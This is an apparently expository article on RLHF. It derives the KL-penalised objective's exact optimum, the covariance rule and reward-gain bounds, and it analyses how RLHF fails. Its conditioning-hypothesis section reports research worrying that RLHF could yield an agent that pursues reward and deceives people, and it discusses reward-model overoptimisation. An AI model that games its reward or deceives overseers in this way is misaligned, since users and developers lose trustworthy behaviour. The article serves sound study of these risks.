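# Why RLHF Works or Fails, and Whether It Optimises Reward and Likelihood Together

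## What RLHF does and what the question means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses and pick the better one, and developers train a second network to predict those choices. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the second network scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to the version it started from. OpenAI researchers worked out the procedure for text between 2019 and 2022, and it became a standard stage in building chatbots.

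The training signal is only a prediction of human approval, so a higher score may not mean better responses. It is also unclear whether training raises the score by shifting the language model toward responses that are more probable under the starting model, or toward responses the starting model would rarely have produced.

### The pipeline

A pretrained language model continues text. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, part of Nathan Lambert's online RLHF course, gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base is prompted with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The output begins with George W. Bush and goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, which is a plausible way for a document to continue but a poor answer to a question.

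RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT and became the template for later work. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good behaviour, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. A frozen copy of the resulting model serves as the reference model, and a second copy is the policy, which further training changes. Formally, a policy is a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x.

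Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked four to nine responses. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Comparing responses is easier than the alternatives, such as giving each one an absolute score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which first applied the method to large pretrained language models, reported that people in early trials struggled to give consistent absolute scores. Comparisons are noisy too, and Ouyang and colleagues' training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

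To turn choices into scores, developers assume that each response has a hidden quality r(x, y) and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their qualities. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write as

P(A preferred to B | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

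If the gap is zero, each response has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons measure only differences in quality and the zero point is arbitrary.

The reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Developers adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula above. Ouyang and colleagues tested such models on new people by training them on the choices of four groups of labellers and predicting those of a fifth. The models were 69.6% accurate for the new group, against 72.4% for the labellers whose choices they were trained on. That is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

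The last stage is reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates a response to a prompt, and the reward model, rather than a person, scores the finished text. PPO then raises the probability of the tokens in responses that scored better than expected and lowers it for those that scored worse. It clips each update to limit how far a single batch moves the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating this stage as supervised fine-tuning with a different loss. The policy produces its own training examples, so the responses change during training, and the reward model eventually scores text unlike what people compared.

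RLHF was built to produce output that people prefer, and it did so from the start. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. An earlier paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), reported that people preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. Both results date from the GPT-3 era and measure the approval of paid labellers working under instructions.

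### The objective and its penalty

PPO does not maximise the reward alone. The quantity it tries to raise is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, and E an average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over those same responses. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose only two responses exist, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The weight β sets the price of one nat in units of reward, and a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model.

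Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, using a reward from a classifier of positive and negative product reviews, and had it continue passages from novels. One continuation began "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The text was still gibberish when they added a bonus for varied output. The classifier had been trained on real reviews, which gave it no basis for scoring strings like these.

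Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs, and it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, it was also part of the specification, because labellers judged only the style of a continuation and the researchers relied on the penalty for coherence and relevance. Stiennon and colleagues kept the first two reasons. Ouyang and colleagues gave one, to limit overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. The penalty therefore began as a safeguard against a faulty reward, and raising the likelihood of any text was at most a side benefit.

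### Three things called likelihood

Writers on RLHF use "likelihood" for at least three quantities, and a claim that is true of one can be false of another.

The quantity at issue in the question of whether RLHF optimises reward and likelihood together is the reference likelihood: the log-probability that the reference model assigns to the responses the policy produces, E[log π_ref(y|x)]. It is high when the policy writes things that the starting model would readily have written. An older paper on generating melodies and molecules shows how it relates to the penalty. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, first tried adding the pretrained model's log-probability directly to the task reward. The best policy under that sum is deterministic, so it always picks the same next note. They then replaced the added term with a KL penalty. Expanding the logarithm shows what changed:

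−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π_ref(y|x)] + H(π)

Here H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The RLHF objective therefore contains the reference likelihood with weight β, but it also contains an entropy term with the same weight. The entropy term raises the objective when the policy spreads out its probability, including onto responses that are improbable under the reference model.

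In the two-response example, both responses have probability 0.5 under the reference model, so the reference likelihood is ln 0.5, about −0.69, for any policy. The whole divergence of 0.37 nats comes from lost entropy. A policy can thus increase the KL divergence without lowering the reference likelihood, and the KL divergence alone does not show whether that likelihood rose or fell. In general it can do either, depending on which responses the reward favours and how the exact optimum of the objective reweights them.

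The probability that the policy gives to human-written text is a different quantity. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both maximise it, but RLHF does so only if developers add it to the objective. Ouyang and colleagues added it after plain PPO lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Their method, PPO-ptx, adds a term for the log-probability of pretraining text, which greatly reduced these drops without lowering labeller approval. However, assigning high probability to human text does not guarantee approval. During supervised fine-tuning, Ouyang and colleagues found that the fit to held-out demonstrations got worse after one pass through the data, while reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving over further passes. Stiennon and colleagues had already explained why likelihood and approval might diverge.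 Maximum likelihood does not distinguish between a made-up fact and a harmless choice of synonym, and it rewards imitating bad human writing as well as good.

In the last usage, likelihood means the probability of the labellers' recorded choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. Fitting a reward model maximises this probability, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same principle to the policy itself, without a separate reward model. This likelihood can be high while the policy's responses are improbable under the reference model, since the formula has no term for how often the reference model would write either response.

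### Four places where it can go wrong

An RLHF run can give poor results because the objective is wrong, the reward model is wrong, there is too little data, or the optimiser never reaches the optimum. The early papers include an example of each.

Ouyang and colleagues knowingly trained toward a target other than the one they cared about most. Their labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, even when a request was potentially harmful, but prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Even a perfect optimiser with a perfect model of the training labels would therefore have aimed at helpfulness first. Ziegler and colleagues trained toward the wrong target by accident, though the rest of their training process worked correctly. A change in their code flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, which left the pull toward natural language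 intact. Because the labelling instructions gave sexually explicit text the lowest ratings, the policy learned overnight to answer every prompt, however innocent, with fluent text of that kind.

Faults in the reward model are harder to notice. On Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues' summariser beat human-written summaries in 96% of comparisons, but it copied whole sentences from the post 71% of the time. A baseline that copied the first three sentences did slightly better. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and that the reward model had therefore learned to favour copying instead of the quality they wanted. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, distinguishes such label error from generalisation error, where the labels are sound but the network extends them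 badly to new responses. Both can have the same effect on training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature, and constructs a case with two possible outputs in which RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable ones even though the reward looked predictive in training.

How much data is enough depends on the task and on where the data come from. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues got similar results from 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons, and worse results from fewer than 5,000. Summarisation was more demanding. With 60,000 labels, a policy often wrote inaccurate summaries if its reward model had been trained only on the original model's responses. Labellers preferred a policy whose reward model had been trained on the same number of labels but also on responses from later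 in training. The two sets of labels differed in coverage, meaning how well the labelled responses represent those that a good policy would give.

The optimiser can also fall short when everything else is right. Ziegler and colleagues checked this on a task where they had defined the reward themselves, so they could estimate the best reward attainable at each KL divergence. After two million training samples, PPO was still well below that estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap. Runs with the same β but different random seeds also sometimes finished at quite different divergences, so the formula alone does not determine what a real run produces.

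A weak optimiser can mask a bad reward model and limit its damage, because the policy never reaches the responses that the reward model overrates. Improving the optimiser may then make the result worse. A reward model that scores better does not guarantee a better policy either. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, pointed out that RLHF rests on separate assumptions about the reward model and the optimiser. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that developers train reward models to classify preferences accurately, which is a different goal from producing a good policy.

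For this reason, no single kind of evidence settles whether RLHF works. A theorem about the exact optimum concerns the objective, not whether PPO reaches that optimum. Bounds on sample size concern the data, usually on the assumption that the preference model is correct. An experiment with a known true reward can isolate faults in the reward model, because the experimenters can measure how far the proxy reward diverges from the true one. Complaints about a deployed chatbot are the most realistic evidence but the hardest to trace to a cause, because one or more of the four faults could have produced them.

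### How open the question is

The RLHF Book calls what RLHF training offers models the biggest question about the method, and says it is still hard to answer. AISI's *Learning Theory* agenda poses a more precise version about individual training steps, and lists it among questions for which the institute knows of no prior work. A policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the score fastest. AISI calls a direction value-improving if it raises the true utility that people care about, and Goodharting if it raises the learned reward but not the true utility. The name comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. AISI asks whether, for a given RLHF pipeline, researchers can split the gradients at every point into these two parts and then put an upper bound on how far training diverges in the long run.

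The local half of this question is simple geometry if one knows the true reward. To first order, a small step changes the true reward by the inner product of the step with the true reward's gradient, so the part of the step at right angles to that gradient contributes nothing. But developers can't compute the true reward, which is why they use a reward model. The long-run half is harder because each update changes the responses on which the next gradient depends, and a step that is harmless now can carry the policy to a region where the reward model is wrong. AISI listed the question because it had not seen an answer, but it may have missed one. It has also funded 60 alignment projects from more than 800 applications, in fields that include learning theory.

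## The exact optimum of the RLHF objective

The RLHF objective has an exact solution. To get the optimal policy for each prompt, we multiply the reference model's probability of every response by exp(reward/β), then rescale the results so that they sum to one. The result is called the tilted distribution. Its formula, which takes a few lines of algebra to derive, shows what happens to reward and reference likelihood when training works perfectly.

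### Deriving the tilted distribution

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. As a sum over all possible responses y, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · log[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

This is almost −β times a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the terms π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to one, so they do not form a probability distribution. Let Z be their sum, and divide by it:

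Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Replacing π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) with Z · π*(y) in the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, because log u is at most u − 1 for any positive u. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective therefore has exactly one maximiser, π*, and its maximum value is β log Z. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) sets out this identity for language models. The identity requires Z to be finite, which fails for some heavy-tailed rewards.

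Z cancels when one compares two responses a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] · exp( [r(a) − r(b)] / β )

A one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of a response by 2.72 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A response with probability zero under the reference model also has probability zero at the optimum, however high its reward. Adding the same number to every reward for a prompt does not change the optimum.

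### Reward, likelihood and entropy

With the KL penalty split into reference likelihood and entropy, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] + β · E[log π_ref(y)] + β · H(π)

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) trained chatbots with a KL penalty and compared the last term to entropy regularisation, a standard way of keeping a policy's choices varied.

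The optimum π* has the highest reward of any policy at the same KL divergence, because a policy with the same divergence and more reward would have a higher J. But π* need not make the best trade-off between reward and reference likelihood. Another policy can match its reward and have a higher reference likelihood, if its entropy is low enough that its J is still lower.

Without the entropy term, the objective is the average of a fixed score, r(y) + β log π_ref(y). Barring ties, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, as in Jaques and colleagues' first attempt with melodies.

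*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) separates the two halves of the penalty, keeping β for the reference likelihood and giving the entropy its own weight, α. The algebra above then yields an optimum proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

Setting α equal to β recovers standard RLHF. As α shrinks towards zero, the probability gathers on the highest-scoring response.

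To see what α does, suppose two responses are equally probable under the reference model and 73% of labellers prefer the first, which is a reward gap of one point under the Bradley-Terry formula. With α = 1, the policy also writes the first response 73% of the time, matching the split among labellers. With α = 0.1, it writes the first response more than 99.99% of the time, much as a majority vote would. Which is better depends on why 27% of labellers disagreed. The smaller α removes noise if they made mistakes, but it removes their preferences if they wanted something different. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* used a dataset in which raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and the method worked best at values of α between these extremes.

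*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) goes further and drops the reference likelihood. Its method maximises entropy subject to a constraint on quality. If mean reward measures quality, the solution is proportional to exp(λ · r(y)) for some number λ. This is the tilted distribution with a reference model that gives every response the same probability. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), makes the same connection starting from the KL penalty, which reduces to an entropy bonus when the reference distribution is uniform. The reference likelihood is then the same for every response, so it doesn't affect the optimum.

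### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward) gives 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739, which sum to Z = 2.154. Dividing by Z gives the optimal probabilities, which are 0.28 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.34 for C.

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean reward | Mean reference log-likelihood | Entropy | KL divergence | Objective J |
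|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |
| RLHF optimum | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | −1.39 | 1.09 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Mix of B and C | 0 | 0.935 | 0.065 | 1.06 | −1.27 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.03 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.20 | 0 | 1.20 | −0.20 |

Perfect training roughly doubles the mean reward, from 0.50 to 1.06. It also lowers the mean reference log-likelihood from −0.90 to −1.39, even though the objective gives that term a positive weight. The optimal policy's answers are therefore less probable under the starting model, on average, than the starting model's own answers.

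The RLHF optimum lowers likelihood more than its reward requires. A mix of about 93.5% B and 6.5% C has the same mean reward and a log-likelihood of −1.27, the highest possible at that reward. The mix is not optimal for RLHF because it gives A no probability and C very little, which cuts the entropy to 0.24. It scores 0.03 on the full objective, far below the 0.50 that the reference model scores with no training.

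Without the entropy term, each answer's score is its reward plus its log-likelihood, which is −0.51 for A, −0.20 for B and −0.30 for C. The optimal policy then puts all its probability on B, which has neither the highest likelihood nor the highest reward.

If the rewards are reversed, so that A earns 2, B earns 1 and C earns 0, the optimum becomes 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02. Mean reward rises from 1.50 to 1.81, and mean log-likelihood also rises, from −0.90 to −0.65. The objective, β and the reference model are the same in both cases, so whether likelihood rises depends only on which answers the reward favours.

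### The covariance rule

A short calculation turns the two examples into a general rule. Let η stand for 1/β, so that a larger η means a weaker penalty, and write π_η for the optimum at that value. At η = 0 the policy is the reference model. Taking the logarithm of the tilted distribution gives

log π_η(y) = log π_ref(y) + η · r(y) − log Z(η)

Now increase η slightly. The first term does not change, and the second grows at the rate r(y). The rate for log Z(η) follows from differentiating the sum that defines Z:

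d log Z / dη = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(η · r(y)) · r(y) / Z = E_η[r]

The log-probability of each response changes at the rate r(y) − E_η[r], where E_η[r] is the policy's current mean reward. Responses gain probability if they score above this mean and lose it if they score below.

Let f(y) be any property of a response that does not depend on η, such as its length. The mean of f changes only because the probabilities do:

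d E_η[f] / dη = Σ π_η(y) · f(y) · ( r(y) − E_η[r] ) = Cov_η(f, r)

As the penalty weakens, the mean of any property changes at a rate equal to its covariance with reward under the current policy. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low.

If f is the reward, the covariance is the variance of the reward, which cannot be negative. Weakening the penalty therefore raises the mean reward of the exact optimum, unless every response the policy can produce has the same reward, in which case the mean does not change. If f is log π_ref(y), the covariance can have either sign, so reference likelihood rises only while responses with higher rewards tend to be more probable under the reference model. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in the example, the variance of the reward under the reference model is 0.45 and the covariance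 of reward with log-likelihood is −0.37. Reversing the rewards leaves the variance unchanged and makes the covariance +0.37.

The same holds for the quality that developers want. If f is the true reward and r is the proxy, f rises only while it covaries positively with r across the current policy's responses. Strong agreement between f and r on the reference model's responses therefore guarantees only that f rises at first.

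The qualification about the current policy matters because the sign can change as β falls. Suppose the reference probabilities of A, B and C are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but their rewards are 4, 0 and 5. At first, B loses probability mostly to the common answer A, and the mean log-likelihood rises from −0.90 to −0.88 at β = 4. Once B is rare, probability moves mainly from A to C, because C has the higher reward. The mean log-likelihood drops to −1.07 at β = 1 and approaches −2.30, the value for C alone, as β approaches zero. Measurements could therefore show reward and likelihood rising together early in training, and likelihood falling as reward rises later.

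With many prompts, the rule applies to each prompt separately, and the overall rate is the average of the covariances within prompts. Differences between prompts don't affect this rate, because training can only move probability among answers to the same prompt. For example, if a reward model scores answers about simple facts higher than poems, and those answers are also easier to predict, reward and likelihood would be positively correlated in data pooled across prompts. That correlation would not contribute to the rate.

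This affects how to read the main published measurement of reward against reference likelihood. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) sampled text from one RLHF-trained model based on Llama 2 7B. They generated 2,000 texts at each of 25 settings, which varied the sampling method and its temperature (how random the output is). Among individual texts, reward and reference likelihood tended to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.38. They then resampled these texts into 50,000 large collections and compared the collections' averages. The correlation between these averages was −0.93, so collections with higher average reward tended to have lower average reference likelihood.

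Tan and colleagues use the tilted distribution to explain the negative correlation. The log-probability of a text under π* is its reference log-likelihood plus r/β, minus log Z. In a large sample from π*, the average of that log-probability settles near a constant, so a sample with higher average reward must have lower average reference log-likelihood. The argument is correct but weaker than it sounds, because in a large sample drawn in the ordinary way, average reward and average log-likelihood also each settle near a constant, so neither varies much. Averages over such samples also have the same correlation as the individual texts. Strongly reversing the sign of the correlation requires changing how one samples, which Tan and colleagues did by varying the sampler and the temperature.

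Their result therefore describes what users give up when they change the temperature of a finished model. Every collection came from the same trained model, so the result cannot show whether training raised or lowered the reference likelihood. The positive correlation among individual texts cannot show this either, because it pools 1,000 prompts.

### The Bayesian reading

The tilted distribution has the same form as a posterior under Bayes' rule, which weights each possibility in a prior distribution by how well it accounts for some evidence, then rescales the result. Korbak and colleagues take the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the weight. RLHF then amounts to updating the reference model on the information that its output meets a standard.

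If β = 1 and rewards are never positive, exp(r(y)) lies between 0 and 1 and can be read literally as the probability that response y passes a test. For example, if r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, π* is exactly the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive. The sign restriction is minor, because subtracting a large enough constant from any reward with an upper limit makes it nonpositive without changing π*.

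For the three answers, subtracting 2 gives rewards of −2, −1 and 0, and chances of passing of 0.135, 0.368 and 1. If we draw 1,000 answers from the reference model, about 81 of the 600 A's pass, along with 110 of the 300 B's and all 100 C's. Their shares are 28%, 38% and 34%, the same as the RLHF optimum. This procedure, called rejection sampling, reaches the optimum without any training, but it discards 71% of the answers. With longer responses and smaller values of β, the share discarded soon becomes too large for the method to be practical.

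In this picture, β sets how many tests a response must pass, because raising a probability to the power 1/β is the same as requiring 1/β independent passes. With β = 0.1, a response must pass ten times in a row, so one with a 90% chance of passing each test passes all ten only 35% of the time. A small β thus treats a single network's score as if many independent judges had confirmed it.

The algebra of the first derivation is that of variational inference, which chooses the distribution closest to a posterior from a tractable family. Korbak and colleagues argue that this explains the penalty better than the usual account, in which it is a patch on reward maximisation. Without a penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring response or responses. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even with a perfect reward and optimiser, because the objective does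 not reward variety. Their interpretation also separates errors in the target distribution from failures to reach it.

They then make a bolder claim, that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution and not because it maximises reward. Their evidence is that maximising reward without the penalty produces degenerate text, whereas the method of generative distributional control gets results comparable to RLHF's by minimising a different divergence, which is not equivalent to doing reinforcement learning. The comparison supports the view that having a target distribution matters. It is weaker evidence that reward doesn't matter, because someone still has to build people's preferences into the target, whichever method approximates it.

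Whether collapse is a fault also depends on the task. Someone who asks for the shortest route through a maze wants that route, not a sample of fairly short ones. Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for wanting only the best output in tasks such as translation and summarisation. They reply that a full distribution lets users measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's most probable output is often poor. These are reasons to want a spread of answers in general, but they do not show that the reference model's spread is the right one.

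Korbak and colleagues also noted that their account offered little guidance on choosing settings such as β and did not explain why, in published RLHF runs, expected reward had grown roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) also applies Bayes' rule, but to the reward model. The hypotheses are possible settings of the reward model's parameters, and the evidence is the set of human comparisons. Training the reward model then means finding the single most probable setting. Taken together, the two readings show that RLHF takes a shortcut. It updates the policy on one fitted reward model as though that model's scores were certain, ignoring any uncertainty the comparisons left about the right reward. A fully Bayesian method would average over the reward models that fit the data. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language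 models with human preferences*, suggests something similar for disagreements about values, where the training signal would combine several views of what is good.

The thesis also treats each stage of building a model as another update, with one stage's posterior as the next stage's prior. If developers train to the exact optimum, make the result the new reference model and train to the optimum again with the same reward and β, they get the same policy as a single run with β/2. The overall penalty can therefore be weak after several rounds, even if β is large in each one.

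### The conditioning hypothesis

All of this describes the optimum of the RLHF objective. Hubinger and colleagues' *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which is about using language models safely as predictors of text, considers whether it also describes the networks that RLHF produces. The paper defines the RLHF conditioning hypothesis as the claim that RLHF is well modelled as producing a predictor that implements a particular conditional of the pretrained distribution. Hubinger and colleagues worry that RLHF may instead produce an agent that pursues high reward and may deceive people to get it.

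The difference matters for safety because, if the hypothesis holds, developers can choose a condition they consider safe and design a reward that selects it. If training instead produces an agent, there is no reason to expect that changing the condition will stop it from pursuing its goal. Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. In his thesis, Korbak distinguishes his own result, that RLHF implements conditioning in the limit, from the hypothesis, which is a stronger claim about policies trained in practice.

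Even in the limit, maximising a reward is only loosely equivalent to conditioning. In Hubinger and colleagues' simplest example, the reward is 1 if a camera image contains a cat and 0 otherwise. Maximising that reward amounts to conditioning on a cat, but with a penalty, the exact optimum only makes cat images more likely. If 10% of the reference model's images contain cats, the share rises to 23% at β = 1 and passes 99.9% only when β falls to about 0.1.

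Other rewards don't correspond to a clear condition. For example, text by a helpful AI and text by an AI pretending to be helpful both score well on a reward for helpfulness. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some definite property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. At β = 1, the tilted distribution is then an exact conditional distribution. Failing that, they recommend a bounded reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no response's probability can change by more than a factor of exp(R/β).

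The hypothesis also has to be stated carefully, because nearly every policy is formally a tilted version of its reference model, including the policy of a deceptive agent. Any policy π that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference model is the exact optimum for the reward β · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]. Tan and colleagues, following the work that introduced DPO, call this the policy's "secret" reward function. The output distribution on known prompts therefore cannot by itself settle whether a model is a predictor or an agent. The hypothesis has content because it predicts that in new situations the model would go on writing whatever best fits its condition, whereas an agent would do whatever served its goal.

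Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which training could turn a predictor into an agent. A model that predicts a helpful person's text must already represent how that person pursues goals. If training builds on what the network already contains, it might keep this goal-seeking machinery and discard the other predictive abilities that the narrower task doesn't need. If training instead favours the simplest network that scores well, it might produce an agent. A simple goal, plus the ability to work out what earns reward, might take less information to encode than a condition such as "text by the right sort of helpful assistant". They think the hypothesis is more likely to hold in the first case, where starting from a predictor affects the result. In that case, they expect mixing pretraining into RLHF, or adding a KL penalty, to help preserve the model's general ability to predict text.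 The paper reports no experiment that tests either argument.

The main objection to applying the exact result to real systems is that a trained network need not be the optimum. Korbak and colleagues note that π* may lie outside the set of distributions that a language model of a given design can represent. Gradient training may also stop short of the best policy within that set. Hubinger and colleagues note that RLHF-trained models often lose more variety than the limit would allow, and take this as a hint that other departures may exist.

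The objective averages over the prompts used in training, and the tilted distribution is the best policy for each of them. The objective does not constrain the policy on other prompts, so even a network that matches π* exactly in training could behave differently when a user asks a new kind of question.

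## How much reward can be gained, and what it costs in likelihood

The amount that training can raise the reward depends on how much rewards vary among the reference model's own responses. If those rewards roughly follow a bell curve, the gain grows at most with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the maximum gain takes four times the divergence. The drop in reference likelihood depends instead on whether high-reward responses are also probable under the reference model.

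### The square-root bound

Take a single prompt, and let m be the mean reward of the reference model's responses. The reward is sub-Gaussian with scale s if, for every number λ,

log E_ref[ exp( λ(r − m) ) ] ≤ λ²s²/2

A normal distribution with standard deviation s satisfies this with equality, so the condition says roughly that extreme rewards are no more common than they would be under that normal distribution. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that every policy π then satisfies

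E_π[r] − m ≤ √( 2s² · KL(π ‖ π_ref) )

The bound follows from the maximum of the RLHF objective. Whatever β is, no policy scores above β log Z. Subtracting m from both sides and applying the sub-Gaussian condition with λ = 1/β gives

E_π[r] − m ≤ β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + s²/(2β)

The left side does not depend on β, so we can choose the value that minimises the right side, β = s/√(2 · KL). Each term on the right then equals s · √(KL/2), and their sum is the bound, s · √(2 · KL).

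The tilted distribution reaches this limit when rewards are normally distributed. Multiplying a normal density by exp(r/β) and rescaling gives another normal density with the same standard deviation and a mean higher by s²/β. The KL divergence is s²/(2β²), so the bound is also s²/β. A divergence of 0.5 nats gives a gain of 1 standard deviation, 2 nats gives a gain of 2, and 8 nats gives a gain of 4.

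The bound helps explain the square-root growth in reward that Bai and colleagues (2022) and Gao and colleagues (2023) reported for RLHF runs. Mroueh stresses that a better algorithm cannot beat the bound, because it applies to every policy, regardless of training method. But the bound is only an upper limit, so a badly trained policy can increase its divergence without gaining any reward.

As with the covariance rule, s measures only the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt. Computing it from scores pooled across prompts gives a ceiling that is too high.

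The inequality limits decreases as well as increases, and it applies to any property of a response. If the true quality of responses is sub-Gaussian with scale s under the reference model, a policy 2 nats away can't raise or lower average quality by more than 2s. A limit on KL divergence therefore caps the damage that a bad reward model can do, provided that very bad responses are rare enough under the reference model.

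Heavier tails allow larger gains at the same divergence. For sub-gamma rewards, whose tails can be as heavy as an exponential distribution's, Mroueh proves a looser bound that adds a term proportional to the divergence. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a tilted policy with a divergence of 1.84 nats gains 3.30 standard deviations, compared with 1.92 for normal rewards. Reward models usually end in a linear layer with no upper limit on its output, so their design doesn't rule out heavy tails. A large gain is useful only if the extreme scores are correct.

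### Best-of-n and its KL divergence

The simplest way to raise reward involves no training of the policy. Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Researchers often compare it with RLHF by plotting reward against KL divergence, which requires knowing how far best-of-n moves from the reference model. The usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

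Each response has a rank u, the fraction of the reference model's responses that score lower. If ties are impossible, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw from the reference model, and the highest of n such ranks has density n · uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the highest rank, log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]. Since E[log u] is −1/n for the highest rank, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

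For n = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 16 draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The square-root bound at 1.84 nats is 1.92 standard deviations, so picking the best of 16 responses achieves 92% of the largest gain possible at that divergence.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the policy almost always returns the better response and the divergence approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing. At n = 16, the formula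 overstates the divergence by more than a nat.

The formula is accurate when the reference model is unlikely to produce the same response twice in n draws. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula fails when a few responses hold most of the probability. When they tested Google's Gemma 9B on questions such as "What is the capital of France?", using the response's own log-likelihood as the reward, the formula already overestimated the divergence at n of about 20. They propose an estimate that also uses the reference probability of the chosen response. They conjecture that the average of this estimate never falls below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials support the conjecture, but they have not proved it.

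Mroueh extends the upper bound beyond the finite sets of responses and distinct rewards that Beirami and colleagues assumed, and gives conditions under which the formula is exact. Published comparisons that used the formula therefore, if anything, overstated best-of-n's divergence and made the method look worse than it was.

### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

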